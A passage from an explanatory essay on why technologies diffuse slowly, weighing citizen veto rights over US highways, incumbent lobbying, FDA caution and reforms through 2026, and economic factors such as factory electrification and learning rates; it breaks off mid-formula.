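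In 2016 dollars, a mile of interstate highway cost $8.5 million from 1958 to 1963, and about $16 million more by the mid-1980s. The trend turned upwards in 1969 or 1970. Terrain, water and population density explained almost none of the increase. Construction wages and material prices rose far too little to account for it, but states were using more labour and materials per mile.

To look for causes, they compared average costs before 1970 with costs from 1970 onwards. After they allowed for geography, the difference was $5.9 million a mile. They then estimated how much of it each factor would explain if its relationship with cost had stayed as it was before 1970:

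explained increase = β_before × (X_after − X_before)

Here X is the average level of a factor, such as household income, and β_before is the additional cost per mile associated with one more unit of that factor before 1970. Rising incomes and house prices together explained 53% of the increase. The number of court cases per person that mention "land use" explained 38% alone, though the figure in the paper's introduction is about a quarter. All three together explained 65%, so adding court cases to incomes and house prices raised the share by only 12 percentage points.

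Brooks and Liscow propose that much of the increase came from "citizen voice", meaning new laws, court rulings and social movements that let people influence government directly. Congress passed at least 11 major laws of this kind between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. In a 1971 case about a highway through Overton Park in Memphis, the Supreme Court made it easier to challenge agencies' decisions. Richer states paid significantly more per mile only after 1970. The share of miles with elevated sections also rose by 28%, routes became more winding, and noise walls, which hardly existed before the 1970s, became common.

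Interstate 696 near Detroit illustrates the change. The state built one section in the 1960s with little resistance. The next section, from the 1980s, cost three times as much. Residents opposed it for decades, using lawsuits and the new laws, because it would divide a largely Jewish community. In the final compromise, the state sank the road below ground level, built three 700-foot plazas over it, added noise walls and footpaths, and hired a rabbi as a consultant.

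The researchers call their evidence for citizen voice suggestive, and it has gaps. Their count of cases that mention "land use" includes disputes unrelated to highways, and many other things increased over the same years. Their two methods are also hard to reconcile. With one, they find no significant link between income and cost before 1970, yet with the other they use the pre-1970 link to explain part of the later increase. The number of local governments per resident, a rough measure of how many bodies might object, did not explain a significant part of the rise in costs. Federal funding may have made concessions easier, since it covered 90% of the cost.

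The data also don't show whether the additional spending was wasteful. Richer people may reasonably want quieter roads, and a noise wall can be worth its cost to the people who live behind it. A more expensive road can also be good value if more people use it. *Does the US have an Infrastructure Cost Problem?* (Turner, Mehrotra and Uribe, 2023) found that the price of an Interstate lane mile rose sharply between 1992 and 2008, but the public cost of providing the network, relative to its use, fell by almost half because traffic grew and interest rates fell.

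### Makers of the old technology

Firms that profit from an old technology have a different reason to obstruct a new one, and they may lobby for rules that hold it back everywhere rather than fight individual projects. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2005) argue that such lobbying is worthwhile only when the two technologies are close competitors, because customers will choose a far better technology despite the barriers.

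In their model, customers choose the new technology if

d × (p_old / p_new)^α > 1

where d is its productivity relative to the old one, p_old and p_new are the prices, and α measures how output responds to inputs. Suppose α is 0.5 and regulation makes the new technology twice as expensive as the old. It then has to be at least 41% more productive to win. The old producer gains from lobbying against a technology that is 20% better, but would waste its money against one that is twice as good. The barrier only causes a delay, because the new technology eventually becomes cheap enough to succeed anyway.

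"Lobbies and Technology Diffusion" tests the idea indirectly, because nobody has good historical records of lobbying. It uses data on 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries over about two centuries, and separates technologies with a close predecessor from those without one. The telegraph, for example, had no close rival, and cut the time to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes. The telephone improved on the telegraph by a factor of less than three. If lobbying matters, institutions that make legislators easy to influence should slow telephones more than telegraphs.

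The results fitted this prediction. Technologies with a close predecessor spread relatively faster in democracies and in countries with effective courts, and relatively slower under military governments and where legislatures had more freedom of action. The researchers attribute about half of the variation in the spread of these technologies to these differences. But the result for courts disappeared under several alternative methods. When the researchers allowed for lasting differences between countries in how each group of technologies spread, the effects of democracy and military rule halved, and in the main version only the effect of legislative freedom remained significant.

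This finding complicates the case against vetoes, because a check on the legislature can also stop it from protecting an old industry. But the measure gives the highest score to legislatures that can override the executive, so it may partly reflect how many centres of power a lobbyist can approach.

Proponents of this view use nineteenth-century China as their main historical example. Boat owners opposed the railways, as did officials who profited from carrying the rice tax by canal. Opponents blew up bridges, and officials refused permits or kept the lines off good terrain. By the end of the century, China had 829 kilometres of railway, while Spain, about a nineteenth of China's size, had 13 times as much. Spain was also richer, so lobbying cannot explain the whole difference.

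### The harms these rights answered

Citizens gained these powers because governments had abused their freedom to build. The US Department of Transportation has estimated that highway construction displaced more than 475,000 households in the first two decades of the Interstate programme. Many were in poor and Black neighbourhoods, and residents had little chance to change the route. The low cost per mile in such places was partly misleading, because the highway budget left out what residents lost. After the Overton Park ruling, the planned highway was never built through the Memphis park.

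Defenders also argue that critics exaggerate the burden. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that about 95% of NEPA reviews were categorical exclusions and fewer than 1% were full impact statements. John Ruple and Kayla Race, who studied federal cases from 2001 to 2013, estimated that opponents sued over only one in 450 NEPA decisions. Given these figures, poor staffing and lack of money are more likely causes of most delays.

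But such averages give the repair of a footpath the same weight as the construction of a power line. The risk of a lawsuit is much greater for the projects that matter most to deployment. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford University examined 355 large energy and transport projects that completed an impact statement between 2010 and 2018, and found that 28% faced lawsuits. Among solar farms, nearly two-thirds did.

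Counting lawsuits also misses what agencies do to avoid them. Agencies commission extra studies and write longer environmental impact statements in case a judge reviews them. Final statements averaged more than 600 pages in the years before the 2023 page limits. Agencies may also choose a more expensive design or drop a project before anyone can sue. Brooks and Liscow think citizen voice raised highway costs mainly through such changes to routes and structures, since the reviews and lawsuits themselves were a small part of spending. Nobody has a reliable count of the projects that fear of litigation prevented, or of the neighbourhoods it saved from being cleared for highways.

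## The view that regulators fear harm more than delay, tested on medical approvals

One federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decides whether to license new medicines and vaccines in the United States. The FDA does not buy the drugs it reviews, and third-party lawsuits rarely delay them. So if approvals are too slow, the main reasons are unlikely to be poor purchasing or too many veto points. Drug approvals are therefore a good test of the third explanation, regulators' fear of blame.

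### Two kinds of error

A *false approval* lets through a product that does more harm than good, and a *false rejection* refuses or delays one that does more good than harm. Journalists can find the victims of a false approval, and Congress can summon the officials who approved the product. The victims of a false rejection die of a disease they already had, and usually nobody can tell which patients the drug would have saved. In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from the libertarian Foundation for Economic Education, the economist Alex Tabarrok describes these victims as lying in "an invisible graveyard".

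Suppose a drug has a probability p of working. If it works it brings a benefit B, and if not it does harm H. An official who gives visible harm an extra weight λ approves the drug only if

pB > λ(1 − p)H

So p must exceed λH / (B + λH). When B and H are equal, an official with no bias (λ = 1) needs p above 50%, but one with λ = 4 needs it above 80%. If B and H are each 1,000 lives and p is 70%, approval would save 400 lives on average, yet the official with λ = 4 would refuse. The same official would approve a drug with a p of 29% if its benefit were ten times its possible harm.

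A λ above 1 is not necessarily a mistake. People may reasonably hold a regulator to a higher standard for harm from treatments it has approved, and a scandal can discourage patients from taking good medicines.

The formula also treats the decision as final, but a regulator can ask for more evidence. Suppose the 1,000 lives are per year, and one more year of trials would settle whether the drug works. Waiting loses an average of 400 lives in that year. It also keeps the drug off the market if it is harmful, which saves an average of 300 lives for each later year that the drug would have stayed on sale. So waiting is worthwhile only if the harm would have gone unnoticed for at least 16 months after that year. The case for delay is weaker when doctors are better at detecting harm after approval.

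In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that FDA officials protect the agency's reputation because its power over a rich industry depends on doctors, scientists and politicians trusting its judgement. Officials have a reason to wait, because withdrawing a drug publicly exposes a mistake, while a drug they delay can still be approved the next year.

But delay can also damage a regulator's reputation if the waiting patients draw attention to themselves. Carpenter (2002) found faster approvals for diseases with richer patient organisations and more press coverage, among about 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters in 1988. In 1992 the agency introduced *accelerated approval*, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease on an indirect sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if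 the company later confirms that patients do better. So λ probably differs between diseases.

### Where the years go

A drug starts in the laboratory and then goes through animal tests. The company sends the results to the FDA and can begin testing in people after 30 days unless the agency objects. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors*, a 2021 report by the trade association BIO and its partners, measured how long each later stage took between 2011 and 2020 and how many drugs passed it. The laboratory figure in the table is a common rough estimate.

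| Stage | Purpose | Average length | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | Find a promising compound and check for obvious dangers | 3–6 years | Very few |
| Phase 1 | Find a safe dose, usually in 20–100 people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Look for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Compare the drug with a placebo or existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients | 3.3 years | 58% |
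| Agency review | Check the evidence, the factory and the label | 1.3 years | 91% |

The FDA's caution delays drugs mainly through the evidence it requires. Its review takes 1.3 of the 10.5 years between the first human test and approval, or about 12%. If the FDA approved every application on the day it arrived, patients would still wait about nine years for the trials. Even if companies could use AI to skip the laboratory stage, as some hope to, they would still have to run the trials.

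It is unclear how much of those nine years to blame on the FDA. Companies would run some trials anyway to choose a dose and to persuade doctors and insurers, and the phases include time for raising money and recruiting patients. The trials also reveal that many drugs are useless or unsafe. Only about 8% of drugs that enter Phase 1 win approval, though companies drop some for commercial reasons. With p that low, even an official with λ = 1 would refuse most drugs at that stage. A drug is much more likely to work by the time the FDA reviews it, so delay is harder to justify then.

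### Thalidomide and the drug lag

Until 1962, an American company could sell a new drug 60 days after it applied, unless the FDA objected. In 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety data. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but there were fewer than 20 known cases in the United States, where Merrell had given samples to doctors. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal.

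Congress responded with a 1962 law that required companies to prove a drug effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with what went wrong with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) argued that the 1962 amendments to US drug law did more harm than good. The number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year in the decade before the amendments to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman estimated from the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size that the number would have stayed at around 40 without the amendments. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on the drugs they bought.

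Critics raised several problems with Peltzman's analysis. The number of new drugs had already been falling since about 1960. Peltzman also inferred the value of drugs from their sales, which McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) doubted were a good guide. Some of the missing drugs were no loss, since the FDA later reviewed about 3,400 products from before 1962 and found roughly 1,050 of them ineffective.

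A comparison with Britain, which had no such law, gives a better idea of the law's effect. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Causes common to both countries may therefore explain a threefold fall, and the American law might explain the remaining factor of two.

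The physician William Wardell drew attention to the "drug lag", the years that Americans waited for medicines already on sale in Europe. He estimated that practolol, a British heart drug of the type called beta-blockers, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then discovered that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The FDA had spared Americans this harm by not approving practolol. But other beta-blockers do save lives after heart attacks, and the FDA did not approve one for that purpose until 1981.

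### What user fees changed

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies a fee for each application. In return, the agency promised to decide on most ordinary applications within 12 months and on urgent ones within six. It used the money to hire reviewers. The Government Accountability Office (2002) found that the median approval time for ordinary drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. The lag behind Europe also reversed. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2012) found that of 190 drugs that both American and European regulators approved, mostly in the 2000s, 64% reached the American market first.

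This did not require a change in the legal standard of evidence, so part of the earlier delay probably came from a shortage of staff rather than from fear. Carpenter and colleagues (2003) found that better funding for FDA staff shortened reviews whether the money came from companies or taxpayers. But the deadlines may also have changed incentives, because a missed date made delay visible.

The benefit to patients is harder to measure. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access saved the equivalent of 140,000–310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused a loss of at most 56,000 years. Philipson and Sun put the monetary value of the gain at $18–31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion.

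The harm from one drug, Vioxx, could reverse this result. The FDA approved the painkiller in 1999 after a six-month review, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson's team counted deaths using reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA, but most side effects are never reported there. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues (2005) compared the medical records of patients on different painkillers and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000–140,000 serious heart problems in the United States. If 44% of these were fatal, as they assumed, the lower figure means about 38,700 deaths. At the 16 years of life per death that Philipson's team used, that is more than 600,000 years of life lost, about twice the highest estimate of the years of life saved by user fees.

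A senior FDA official said Graham's estimate of deaths was the product of a mathematical model, and nobody has shown that a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. Still, the estimate shows how much the balance between the harms of approval and delay depends on rare mistakes with widely used drugs.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) looked for harm from the deadlines themselves. Drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. Because withdrawals are rare, the confidence interval was wide, from 1.3 to 28, and FDA staff disputed the data. Carpenter and colleagues (2012) also found more safety problems among drugs approved just before deadlines. Rushed reviews could explain the pattern, but so could difficult applications that take reviewers right up to the deadline.

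### Too strict for some diseases, too lenient for others

The usual statistical standard for a trial allows a drug with no effect a 2.5% chance of passing. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked whether this standard suits every disease. They used American data on death and disability to estimate the harm from approving a useless drug, which exposes patients to side effects, and from rejecting a good one, which leaves their disease untreated. They also counted patients who get the worse treatment during the trial, then calculated which trial size and threshold would do the least expected harm.

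The best threshold was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills almost all patients with advanced disease within five years. It was 16.6% for cirrhosis, 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure and 1.2% for prostate cancer. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the published version, gives similar ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

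This supports the view that the standard is too strict for deadly diseases. But fear of blame does not seem to be the whole explanation, because it should make the standard too strict for milder diseases as well, and for prostate cancer the standard is too lenient. The uniform 2.5% is more likely a convention, which Montazerhodjat and Lo trace to quality control in manufacturing.

The calculation behind the 27.9% threshold for pancreatic cancer drugs counts harm to health but not financial costs. At that threshold, more than a quarter of useless drugs would pass, and patients or insurers would have to pay for them. The FDA is also more flexible in practice than its conventional limit on false positives suggests, because it often accepts a single trial or an indirect measure of benefit for such diseases. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which can combine new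 results with earlier evidence. Mukherjee (2026), in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, calls the guidance the first comprehensive framework of its kind, but sees a tension in its advice on matching the conventional limit.

### Why Covid-19 vaccines came so quickly

Before 2020, the fastest vaccine to be developed was for mumps, which took about four years. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech eleven months later, on 11 December. The agency still required large trials, with at least two months of safety data on half the participants after their last dose. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 volunteers and Moderna's about 30,000. The FDA reviewed Pfizer's application in three weeks, under an emergency standard lower than the one for a full licence.

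Much of the speed came from money. Operation Warp Speed, a federal programme that began in May 2020, promised to buy vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. It agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised them. It also paid several companies to build production lines and make doses while trials were still running. Some of these bets failed, including one on a vaccine from Sanofi and GSK, whose first version gave older people too little protection and missed the American vaccination campaign.

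Companies also overlapped stages that they normally run one after another. Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose in March 2020 and began Phase 3 in July. FDA reviewers read results as they came in instead of waiting for a complete application.

The pandemic itself shortened the trials, because a vaccine trial ends only when enough participants have fallen ill. Suppose a trial needs 160 cases and has 20,000 people in its placebo group. If 0.4% of them fall ill each month, the trial takes two months. For a disease a tenth as common, it would take 20 months.

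Governments could repeat the advance purchases, overlapping trial stages and early manufacturing for other diseases, but doing so would be expensive. For an ordinary drug, a company that started Phase 3 without waiting for the Phase 2 results would waste its money about 70% of the time. That risk made sense when thousands of people died with each month of delay and trillions of dollars were at stake, but it seldom would for another blood-pressure drug. Governments also couldn't reproduce the high infection rate, and the vaccines relied on decades of earlier research into mRNA, the genetic material in both.

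Covid-19 also changed the politics of delay, by making the people waiting for a vaccine as visible as any victim of a side effect. More than 2,000 Americans a day were dying in December 2020, and newspapers printed the count. Officials became cautious again in April 2021, when they paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for ten days after six reports of a rare clotting disorder among nearly seven million doses. By then most Americans could get a different vaccine, so the pause did less harm than it would have in December.

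### Aducanumab

Patients with Alzheimer's disease also have well-organised advocates, and the FDA approved a drug for them, aducanumab, on weak evidence. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of the drug because an early analysis predicted that they would fail. After analysing more data, it reported that patients on a high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than patients on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers said the evidence did not show that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain.

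The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021. It used accelerated approval, on the grounds that the drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Three of the advisers resigned. Biogen set a price of $56,000 a year. In the trials, about 40% of patients on the high dose had brain swelling or small bleeds, mostly without symptoms. The FDA gave the company about nine years to confirm that the drug helped patients.

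Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then refused to pay for aducanumab outside clinical trials. Few patients took the drug, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. The approval may have been less baseless than it first looked, because two later drugs that remove amyloid modestly slowed decline in large trials. But patients who took aducanumab accepted its risks without good evidence that it would help them. A general fear of visible harm does not easily explain the approval. Carpenter's theory fits better, because officials also had to consider the patients and families asking for the drug.

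### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Marty Makary, who led the FDA from April 2025 to May 2026, announced *national priority vouchers*, which were supposed to cut drug reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. Drugs qualified if they served one of five aims, such as meeting a large medical need or lowering prices. The FDA awarded 22 vouchers and had approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). Several of the approvals came at least eight months early.

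The vouchers showed that the FDA could decide some cases much faster. BioSpace's *Boehringer Wins Speedy Lung Cancer Approval Under Commissioner's Priority Program* (2026) reports that the agency approved a new use of a lung cancer drug six weeks after the company applied. The agency took four months to reject a drug for a rare blood disorder. The drugs were not a fair sample, because they included an antibiotic that the FDA had first approved in 2002 and a higher dose of a familiar obesity drug. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School argued in The Independent's *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program* that the FDA could not do its usual detailed review in one or two months. It is too early to know whether the faster reviews missed any harm.

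Officials' behaviour gave some support to the theory that they fear blame. The Independent's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil* reports that two senior officials in turn declined to sign approvals under the programme, and that officials who sign can face investigations or lawsuits if a drug proves harmful. However, the two officials' stated concern was whether they had the legal authority to sign. Critics also worried about political favours, because the White House had announced vouchers for companies that agreed to cut their prices. In November 2026, Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme. The health department denied this, but the agency had awarded no new vouchers since Makary left.

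In February 2026 the FDA also stopped requiring two large trials by default, and now normally asks for one trial plus supporting evidence. As Mondaq's *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard* explains, a useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial and about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. But a second trial also stops good drugs. Suppose 1,000 drugs reach this stage, half of them work, and a working drug has the usual 80% chance of passing each trial:

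| | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved |
|---|---|---|
| One trial | 400 | 12.5 |
| Two trials | 320 | 0.3 |

The second trial keeps out about 12 useless drugs, but it also keeps out 80 working ones. This is worthwhile only if approving a useless drug is at least 6.5 times as bad as losing a working one. In practice the tradeoff is less severe, because companies can run larger trials or try again, and a second trial can expose flaws in the first.

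The FDA's decision to drop its two-study requirement changes less than it seems to. The agency had already approved roughly 60% of novel drugs over the previous five years on a single study, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, expects the main effect to be on drugs for common diseases. Dropping a trial saves a company $30–150 million, but it may not save much time, because companies often run the two trials side by side. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the number of studies behind each approval had fallen steadily since 2016, and warned that the evidence for safety and effectiveness might be getting weaker.

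Thinner evidence before approval makes it more important to detect problems afterwards, but the FDA has been poor at enforcing the follow-up studies it requires. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, found hundreds of them behind schedule. In another reform, the FDA launched a pilot programme in September 2026 that pairs companies with research institutions to begin human testing sooner, as Wu (2026) reports in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*.

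The FDA lost staff while its leaders promised to move faster. About 3,500 employees left in the cuts of early 2025, and the agency says it lost one-fifth of its review staff that year (Gingery, 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*). Rehiring has been slow. By the end of September 2026, the drug centre had gained a net 10 employees and the centre for vaccines and gene therapies had lost 36, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*.

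Drug approvals have not fallen sharply so far. The FDA approved 56 novel drugs in 2025, compared with 59 in 2024. In the first half of 2026 it approved 26, up from 19 a year earlier, although BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) counts slightly fewer decisions overall. These totals are weak evidence of the reforms' effects, because most of the drugs began trials years before the reforms. They may also understate the damage from the job cuts, which could take longer to appear.

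Changes of leadership had a more immediate effect on individual drugs. In February 2026 Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine centre, refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine. The agency reversed that decision within about a week and approved the vaccine in August, after Prasad had left. Also that month, it approved a melanoma treatment that it had rejected twice under him. Officials faced much the same blame for a bad approval in August as in February, so the views of whoever is in charge must also affect how long patients wait.

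## The view that engineering and economics set the pace

Supporters of the fourth explanation think most of the delay would remain even under perfect institutions. They argue that a technology seldom pays off without *complementary investment*, meaning the new skills, equipment, organisation and rules it needs, and that this investment is slow and expensive. Their standard example is the electrification of American factories, whose private owners could buy electric motors without a regulator's approval.

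### How American factories electrified

The economic historian Paul David made the example famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compared the slow spread of electric power in factories with the disappointing effect of computers on productivity. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) had already traced the change through engineers' reports from the time.

In a typical factory of the 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working, and a single breakdown could stop a whole floor. Turning the shafts used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

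Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. In 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms in a Connecticut textile mill. The motor let the mill use power from a dam upriver, but the work inside did not change.

In the early 1890s some firms began to use *group drive*, dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. A firm could switch off a department it was not using, and typically saved 20–25% of its coal. But fuel made up only 0.5–3% of the cost of production, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost, which was a poor reason to scrap a working steam engine.

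The larger gains came from *unit drive*, which gave each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, move materials with overhead cranes and let in daylight through the roof. The buildings could also be lighter, and many new ones had a single storey. In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker reported that electric drive often raised output by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers, though these figures came from firms that had chosen to electrify.

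These gains required much more than motors. Unit drive needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range. Small firms that could not afford a power plant had to wait for utilities to supply them. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57%. Unit drive became the most common method only around the 1920s, some forty years after the first factory motor.

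| Year | Power for driving machinery, million horsepower | Electric share | Steam, water and other, million horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 9.9 | Under 5% | About 9.4 |
| 1909 | 18.6 | About 25% | About 14 |
| 1919 | 29.4 | 53% | About 14 |
| 1929 | 43.2 | 78% | About 9.5 |

For twenty years, electric motors mostly met growing demand for power instead of replacing older equipment. Steam and water capacity grew by about half between 1899 and 1909 and didn't fall until the 1920s. Electricity's later share of capacity somewhat overstates the change, because giving each machine its own motor (unit drive) requires more motor capacity for the same work.

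Productivity also rose late. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than inputs of labour and capital for about three decades, then more than 5% a year faster between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Electricity was probably not the only cause. Mass immigration had ended and industrial wages rose 50–70% faster than prices over the decade to 1920, which gave firms another reason to get more from each worker.

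### Why measured productivity can fall first

David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, argues that changes of this kind usually take decades and can depress productivity while they last. Old skills and equipment lose value, and firms spend money on methods that turn out to be dead ends. American productivity grew only 0.11% a year between 1988 and 1996, while businesses were buying computers in large numbers.

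In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson added an explanation based on measurement. National accounts record most of what a firm spends on machines as investment, but largely miss the effort it puts into new processes and training. Suppose 100 workers produce goods worth $10 million a year, and their firm assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning its processes. Sales fall to $9 million, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the firm has spent about $1 million of labour on something of lasting value. If the 100 workers then produce $11 million a year, measured productivity rises by 22% from its low point. This overstates the improvement, because the accounts leave out the earlier investment that helped to produce it. On a graph, the dip and later rise look roughly like a J.

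They estimated that American productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed, once they allowed for unmeasured investment connected with research, software and computer hardware. They inferred the value of this investment partly from share prices, so an overvalued stock market would make the estimate too high. The J-curve also gives little help in judging a new technology early on, because a firm that adopts a useless technology will see the same initial fall in productivity but no recovery.

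### How costs fall with experience

The second economic reason for delay is that new technologies are often too expensive at first, and become cheaper only as firms make more of them. The *learning rate* is the percentage by which unit cost falls when cumulative output doubles. If the first unit costs C₁ and the learning rate is r, the cost of unit n is

C(n) = C₁ × n^(log₂(1 − r))

At a learning rate of 20%, unit cost falls by 20% each time cumulative production doubles. After ten doublings, unit 1,024 costs 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of what the first unit did. At a learning rate of 5%, it would cost 60% as much as the first, and at −10%, it would cost 2.6 times as much.

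The calendar time depends on how quickly cumulative output doubles. At 30% annual growth, ten doublings take 26 years. At 7%, they take a century, and permit reform would shorten this only if it also increased production.

Forecasts based on learning rates are very sensitive to the rate. Dugoua and Noailly cite Covert and Sweeney (2022), who estimate a rate of 14–29% for wind turbines. After ten doublings, the cost would be 22% of the original at the lower rate and 3% at the higher one.

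The learning rate also doesn't show why costs fell. Between 2010 and 2023, world solar capacity grew from about 40 to 1,400 gigawatts, a little over five doublings, while panel costs fell by about 90%. This implies a rate of about 36%, well above the usual long-run estimates of 20–25%. Cheaper silicon and intense competition among Chinese manufacturers probably contributed. Lower prices can also cause the growth in capacity, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper for some other reason.

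### Small products and large projects

Small factory-made products tend to have higher learning rates than large structures built on site, partly because their makers get more practice. A large factory can make 1,024 solar panels in an hour, but the world has never built 1,024 power reactors. A panel maker can also correct a fault in the next batch, while the builder of a power station may wait years for another chance, on different ground and with a different crew. Factories can also test risky ideas cheaply, because a failed batch of panels costs far less than a failed dam.

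Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan (2020) compared 41 energy technologies and found that those with smaller units tended to have higher learning rates. Malhotra and Schmidt (2020) argue that complexity and the need for customisation matter as well as size. Insulating an old house, for example, is simple, small-scale work, but every house is different. Dugoua and Noailly add that standard components are easier to transfer between countries, while a steel or cement plant depends on know-how that engineers gain mainly through experience.

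Large custom projects are also harder to budget for. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner use a database of more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries to compare final costs with the budgets when the decision to build was made.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Information technology | 73% |
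| Rail | 39% |
| Roads | 16% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Solar power | 1% |

The figure for information technology is evidence for the economic view, because software projects involve a lot of custom work but have no difficult geology and rarely face objections from neighbours. However, a few disasters raise the average, and most IT projects come much closer to their budgets.

Overruns depend on the original estimate as well as on engineering difficulty, and politicians may accept a low estimate to get a project approved. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui have criticised Flyvbjerg's earlier work on transport for using early budgets, which makes later changes in scope look like overruns. Some of the difference between solar farms and railways may also reflect the buyer, since private companies build most solar farms and governments build most railways.

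Making products smaller also sacrifices economies of scale. A large boiler or turbine usually needs less material per unit of output than several small ones, so engineers made power stations bigger for decades. Smaller units are cheaper overall only if the savings from repetition outweigh the savings lost from scale.

### Old equipment and rational waiting

A firm with working equipment may be right to keep it even when a new technology is cheaper. Suppose an old steam-powered factory costs $80 per unit of output to run, while a new electric one would cost $60 to run and $30 to build. The owner of the steam factory has already paid to build it, so keeping it costs $80 per unit and replacing it would cost $90. A newcomer has to build a factory either way, so if a steam factory also cost $30 per unit to build, the newcomer would choose electricity at $90 over steam at $110.

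David and Wright attribute most of the delay before the 1920s to this problem. Devine likewise found that utilities had more success with firms putting up new buildings than with those that already generated their own power. Some old plants kept their long shafts for decades, and a shoe factory in Maine used them until 1962.

Atkeson and Kehoe (2001), in *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*, tested whether such incentives could account for the delay. In their model, a firm has to build a new plant to get a new technology, and then spends years learning to use it well. Firms hesitate because they would give up what they know about the old plant for a design that is only slightly better at first. The model has no regulators, lawsuits or public buyers, yet electricity spreads at about the speed it did in American factories, where its share of power rose from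 5% to 50% in 20 years. The modeled transition is almost immediate if firms do not need new plants or have not built up so much knowledge of the old ones. Economics alone could therefore have caused the delay, though the model does not prove that it did.

Buyers without old equipment may also wait, if they expect the technology to improve. A firm that buys a long-lasting machine now gains a year of savings over one that buys next year. It also pays a higher price and loses a year's interest on the money. So it should buy only when

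s > (i + d) × P

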